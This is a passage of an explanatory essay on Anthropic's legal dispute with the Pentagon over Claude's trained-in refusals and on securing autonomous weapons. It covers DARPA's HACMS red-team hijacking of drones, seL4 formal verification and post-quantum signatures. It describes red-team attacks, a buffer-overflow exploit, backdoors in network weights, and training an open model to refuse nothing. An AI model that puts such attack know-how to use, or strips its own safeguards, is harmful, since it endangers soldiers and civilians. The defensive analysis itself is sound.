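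This is the best argument for the Pentagon, and Lin's findings about access do not refute it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, the only group that filed a brief for the government in the appeal, argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic had also publicly told the Pentagon which uses it wanted to prevent. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor, which would have been slow and expensive.

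The argument also applies to other leading language models, though, because their developers train them to refuse some requests too, and they are just as opaque. An "all lawful uses" clause gives the Pentagon the right to complain about a refusal, but the model may still refuse. The clause would reduce the risk only if it changed how the supplier trains its models, and only by as much as that change did.

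The "amber" point also needs some qualification, because a frozen copy of Claude doesn't go stale the way an F-35's mission files do. It answers the same question as well next year as it does today, and its users can give it up-to-date documents. It does fall behind newer models, including the enemy's. A supplier that withholds new versions can therefore put the Pentagon at a disadvantage over time, but it has less leverage than a fighter jet's supplier because the Pentagon can buy its next language model from another company.

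### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

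The majority's reading could reach far beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of an online software service that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so could "deny" its function to the government. A developer that can push updates could likewise "manipulate" its product. By that logic, the law would seem to cover SpaceX's control over military satellite terminals, which is far more direct than any control Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

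It could also discourage suppliers from being honest. Anthropic gave the government much of its evidence by publishing its principles and stating its red lines. A supplier that trained the same refusals into its model and kept quiet about them would be more dangerous to the Pentagon and harder to exclude. Amodei had also presented the limits as a judgement about reliability. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer that says its missile is unsafe above a certain temperature is also restricting its use, and a buyer would normally want to know about that limit before a war.

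The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. He noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy and moved only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his timeline.

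On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. Anthropic's main complaint, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words suggest a narrower law. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

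Two days later, the court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' military work. The September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

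### What a buyer can do about trained-in refusals

An army can limit this kind of supplier control without winning a lawsuit. It can insist on the right to keep running a version it has accepted for as long as it likes, so that a supplier's change of policy affects only later versions. It can also save real requests and run them on each new version. If the old version refused 10 out of 5,000 and the new one refuses 60, the testers know which 50 or so to ask about before they install it. A second supplier's model, already tested and running, would handle many of the requests that are still refused.

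An army could also avoid depending on a supplier by training a freely available model not to refuse requests. But it would lose a protection against its own people, because a model that refuses nothing will help a rogue officer as readily as a loyal one.

A simpler solution is for the warship's designers not to rely solely on a language model for any decision the crew needs within seconds. If Claude hasn't recommended a target after half a second, an ordinary program with fixed rules can take over. This protects the crew from refusals, crashes and slow answers, whoever made the model.

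Limits trained into a drone's vision network may be the only control the supplier still has over it. A small vision network can't reason from principles, but its supplier decides what it learns to treat as a target. If the supplier trains it never to attack an ambulance, the drone will usually spare ambulances even when it has no communications link, the supplier opposes the war, and the supplier no longer deals with the buyer. The buyer would have to retrain the network to remove the limit, and it can't do that if only the supplier has the keys.

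## DARPA's attempt to build a drone that cannot be hijacked

Signed commands, timers and limits trained into a weapon work only while its computer runs the software its owner installed. American weapons have often failed to meet that condition. In one test that GAO reviewed for its 2018 audit, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet.

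Operators seldom noticed the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another kept a weapon from working by rebooting it, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. One weapon's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the crew ignored it. Repairs were also slow, and one programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

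A Pentagon testing official told GAO that it makes little difference whether a password lasts hours or days, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on a weapon. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people who could get near it. But the tests probably missed a lot, because most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team got only 41 hours. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) noted that GAO thought the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed with too little attention to cybersecurity.

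There seems to be no comparable public audit of the autonomous drones and AI command software that the Pentagon has bought since, but military authors still describe the same habits. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) complain in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, an Army magazine article, that the Pentagon has learned to accept vulnerable software and patch it after someone finds the flaw.

### The programme and its starting point

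In 2012 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme aimed to build vehicles whose most important software came with a mathematical proof that it worked as intended. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the programme in *The HACMS program*. All three helped to run it for DARPA, so they had an interest in its success.

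The programme used two aircraft, a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the vehicles, documentation and source code. The hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. On the Little Bird, they gained enough access to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by some of the programme's engineers.

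Fisher and colleagues suspect that the quadcopter's maker cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out. Nuclear planners faced the same trade-off but had far more money to spend on it.

### What a machine-checked proof is

Suppose a drone's radio software copies incoming messages into a 256-byte space in memory. Each message begins with its length, n, and the software copies it only if n ≤ 256. An engineer tests lengths of 10, 256, 257 and 1,000. The software correctly accepts the first two and rejects the others.

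But the programmer stored n in a form that allows negative numbers, where a length of 65,535 becomes −1. Since −1 is less than 256, the program starts copying. The copying routine does not use negative numbers and treats −1 as an enormous length, so the message overwrites whatever lies beyond the 256 bytes. An attacker who chooses the message's contents carefully can then run his own program on the drone.

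To prove that the software is safe, the engineer writes a specification, for example "the program never writes outside the 256 bytes", and shows that it holds for every possible length n. If n is above 256, the program copies nothing. If n is between 0 and 256, the message fits. If n is negative, he can't complete the proof, which reveals the bug. Once he adds a check that n is at least 0, the proof covers all 65,536 possible lengths, including the ones nobody would have thought to test.

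For real software, the engineer writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the engineer's reasoning. The proof assistant does not check whether the specification is the right one. A radio that ignored every message would meet a specification that only forbids writing outside the 256 bytes. The HACMS engineers therefore proved both that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication, and that any proper command that reached it would eventually get to the motor controller.

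### A kernel that keeps programs apart

Nobody could prove all of a drone's software correct. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and programmers typically make one to three errors per thousand lines, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). The HACMS engineers therefore concentrated on the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the processor and decides what memory and devices each program may use. They used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that Heiser's group in Australia developed.

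The kernel controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and specifies what its holder may do with it. On the quadcopter, a small program authenticated every command. It was the only program with access to the cryptographic keys, and commands could reach the flight computer only through it. The camera software had a capability to send messages to this program, but not to access its memory. A hacker who took over the camera software could therefore send the program messages, but could not read the keys or give orders to the motors.

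This works only if the kernel always behaves correctly. The developers of seL4 proved that its code meets its specification and that no program can gain more access than the owner's original settings allow. For some processors, they also proved that the machine code matches the source code, so a faulty compiler (the software that translates source code into machine code) could not invalidate these proofs.

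Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of installing this on the Little Bird. They first ran the helicopter's old mission software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. This step added no security by itself. They then split the software into separate parts with narrow channels between them and rewrote the parts that handled communications and cryptography. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

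### Six weeks with administrator rights

The red team tested the rebuilt quadcopter first. The hackers again had the source code and six weeks, but they failed to disrupt the aircraft by radio.

For the next test, DARPA gave the hackers administrator rights inside the Linux part of both aircraft, as if they had already broken into the camera software. After another six weeks, they had not escaped into the other parts or disrupted either aircraft's operation. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

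In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a route around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The camera software simulated tampering by a supplier, and the virus simulated sabotage by a disloyal mechanic. The attacks took over some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. The engineers had also added a geofence, a small program that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and neither attack could make the helicopter leave that area.

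In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, to try to hijack a drone protected in this way. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

These are good results, mainly because the red team started with the source code and a foothold on board, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Six weeks is still short compared with the months or years that GAO's sources expected an enemy to spend. The tests also covered only two types of aircraft, and the engineers on hand knew exactly what the hackers would try to reach.

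### What the proofs leave out

The programme's main tests excluded attackers with physical access to the aircraft. Fisher and colleagues reasoned that remote attacks are the bigger danger because one attacker can hit many vehicles at once. That is sensible for a fleet in the air, but someone who captures a drone can replace the memory chip that holds seL4 and install a different kernel. Anti-tamper hardware is meant to prevent this.

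The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly. Heiser says "all bets are off" if the processor has a design flaw or if someone makes it misbehave with radiation or overclocking. The seL4 proofs do not rule out timing leaks, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes. They also cover only a kernel running on a single processor core, while the Jetson boards in Russian drones have several.

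The assumptions behind a proof do sometimes contain errors. Fisher and colleagues describe a study that tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the compiler's description of the hardware. The researchers found no errors in the proved part after about six years of computing time. The proof was therefore worth having, but it did not prevent errors outside what it covered.

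Some of the failures that GAO described did not come from faulty code. A kernel that has been proved correct can enforce a password check perfectly and still let in someone who has looked up the default password. It can also let in a thief who has headquarters' signing key.

A false sensor signal can defeat even the geofence. If an enemy's fake satellite signals shift a drone's reported position 3 km west, the drone is already 3 km outside its area when it appears to reach the eastern edge.

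The most serious gap for autonomous weapons concerns the neural network. HACMS could tolerate losing the camera program because the aircraft could fly without it. In a drone that picks its own targets, the network's output determines what the drone attacks. A hacker who controls the network's partition can't reach the motors, but he can report a bus as a tank, and the rest of the software will act on that. The Little Bird's mission software checked the data it received from the camera. Such a check can reject an impossible output, such as a target 500 km away, but not a plausible wrong one.

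The network may also give wrong answers even if nobody hacks the drone. Engineers could prove that a program multiplies a network's weights correctly, but the program would still carry out any backdoor trained into those weights. They can't prove that the network identifies tanks correctly, because that would require a specification of "tank", and the network was trained because nobody could write one.

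Separation is still useful in an autonomous weapon. Its designers can put the geofence, the timer and the signature check in partitions that the neural network can't alter. The army could then retrain the network every month without redoing the proofs about the other parts.

### From demonstrations to weapons in service

HACMS impressed Congress enough that it used the fiscal 2019 defence act to direct the Pentagon to study the programme's methods, according to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*. Adoption has been slow, however. Albon's *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (2025) reported that some of DARPA's tools had reached Pentagon programmes but that their use remained limited. Mills and colleagues called the successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed".

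The most prominent trial involves the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that a crew flies remotely. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June 2025 that the Air Force would apply the tools to the Reaper in a project of about 24 months, due to end in mid-2027. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, engineers will analyse older Reaper software to show that the tools find flaws better than conventional testing does. The project may eventually lead to safer Reapers, but it doesn't protect those flying now.

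The closest public work on autonomy is *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025), which describes running the aerospace company Collins's software for cooperating drones on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, but only in a simulation connected to a real processor board. Two of its applications needed more processor cores than seL4 yet supported, so they ran elsewhere in the simulation. The autonomy software ran unchanged in one virtual machine, which is roughly where Boeing's engineers started with the Little Bird. Collins plans to add a firewall and a program that monitors the software's behaviour.

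Heiser writes that unnamed national security systems already use seL4 and that the Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024. Speakers at the seL4 Summit (2026), the annual meeting of the kernel's developers and users, described work on Army ground vehicles, satellites and a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers throw into dangerous places. The engineers working on the robot worry that an enemy might capture it and take it apart. There is still no public example of a weapon in service that selects its own targets and relies on a formally verified kernel.

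One reason is that seL4 has no file system, networking or drivers, and Heiser says most successful users had help from its creators or hired their graduates. A maker of $500 drones would rather start with free Linux software that already works. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposes a way to fit seL4 to existing drones and to secure MAVLink, a popular protocol for commands between a ground station and a drone. If something like this became a free package, makers of cheap drones could add it for little more than the cost of installation.

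### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11, and its developers spent nine more on the proof tools. The proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification twice as large would need about four times the work.

AI ought to reduce this cost a great deal. A proof assistant rejects any invalid step, so an army could let an AI write the proof without trusting the AI, and AI systems already write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. But no public figures show how much AI has cut the cost of proofs for military software. At the 2026 summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 argued that AI is "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry". The claim is plausible, though Kry10 sells an operating system built on seL4 and so has a commercial interest in making it.

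The best-documented progress has been in extending existing proofs to new hardware. At the seL4 Summit (2025), Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13 to 90 per cent in a year, and that one new platform had needed no work from proof specialists. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) completed the proof that seL4 keeps programs from reading each other's data on 64-bit Arm processors, the family that includes the Jetson's. In June it had finished the main correctness proof for a real-time version of seL4 on another type of processor. It is not clear how much AI contributed to any of this work.

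AI has also made unproved software riskier. Alistair Woodman, who represents a community of open-source programmers, said at the 2026 summit that AI analysis of code had been a nuisance in early 2025 but was finding critical flaws in early 2026. An enemy can use the same tools on a drone's software. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaws is worth more when attackers can easily search for them.

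Someone still has to decide what to prove. An AI can draft a specification, but only the army can confirm that the specification covers what the drone must never do.

### Cryptography that lasts as long as the weapon

The engineers behind the HACMS aircraft assumed that the cryptography was strong and that nobody could guess the keys. If an enemy learned to forge signatures, the parts proved correct would still work as specified, but they would execute the enemy's commands. The owner of a weapon that serves for thirty years has to rely on that assumption the whole time.

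Most digital signatures depend on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers or on elliptic curves, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. NIST has therefore standardised replacements, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. Their security depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, such as finding the point nearest to a given spot in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

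On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so longer keys add much less protection than designers had hoped. For example, if breaking a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial, the same doubling raises the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

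The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

The older methods are the more urgent worry. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch away from them because of unpublished discoveries, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record. Britain's cybersecurity agency says these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's lattice results. Outsiders can't judge how serious the unpublished discoveries are, but officials consistently advise replacing the old methods now. Since the new ones may weaken too, the owner of a long-lived weapon should expect to replace its cryptography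 more than once.

The first replacement has to carry a signature of the old kind, or the weapon will reject it. The weapon is safe if the owner installs the replacement while the old method is still sound. If the owner waits until an enemy can forge old signatures, the enemy can install a replacement too, and the owner may have to send a mechanic to every weapon. A missile that has been switched off in a bunker since before the change has the same problem when someone takes it out, because it still accepts old signatures.

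Some weapons can't take the update. If the maker burned the old method into the chip that checks signatures at start-up, the owner has to replace the chip. Buyers should ask about this before they sign a contract, because changing a design costs much less than replacing the chips in 10,000 missiles.

A designer can also require two signatures on every command, based on different mathematical problems, so that a forger has to break both. One of NIST's other standards relies only on hash functions, so progress in solving lattice problems would not affect it. The main drawback is length. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, and the shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420. The difference hardly matters over a launch cable, but the longer signature would take more than 13 days to reach a submerged submarine over a radio link that carries one bit a minute.

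The HACMS design makes it easier to change the signature method, because only the program that checks signatures has to change and the proofs about the kernel remain valid. Attack drones that fly within months of leaving the factory need this less, since their maker can build the next batch with a better method.
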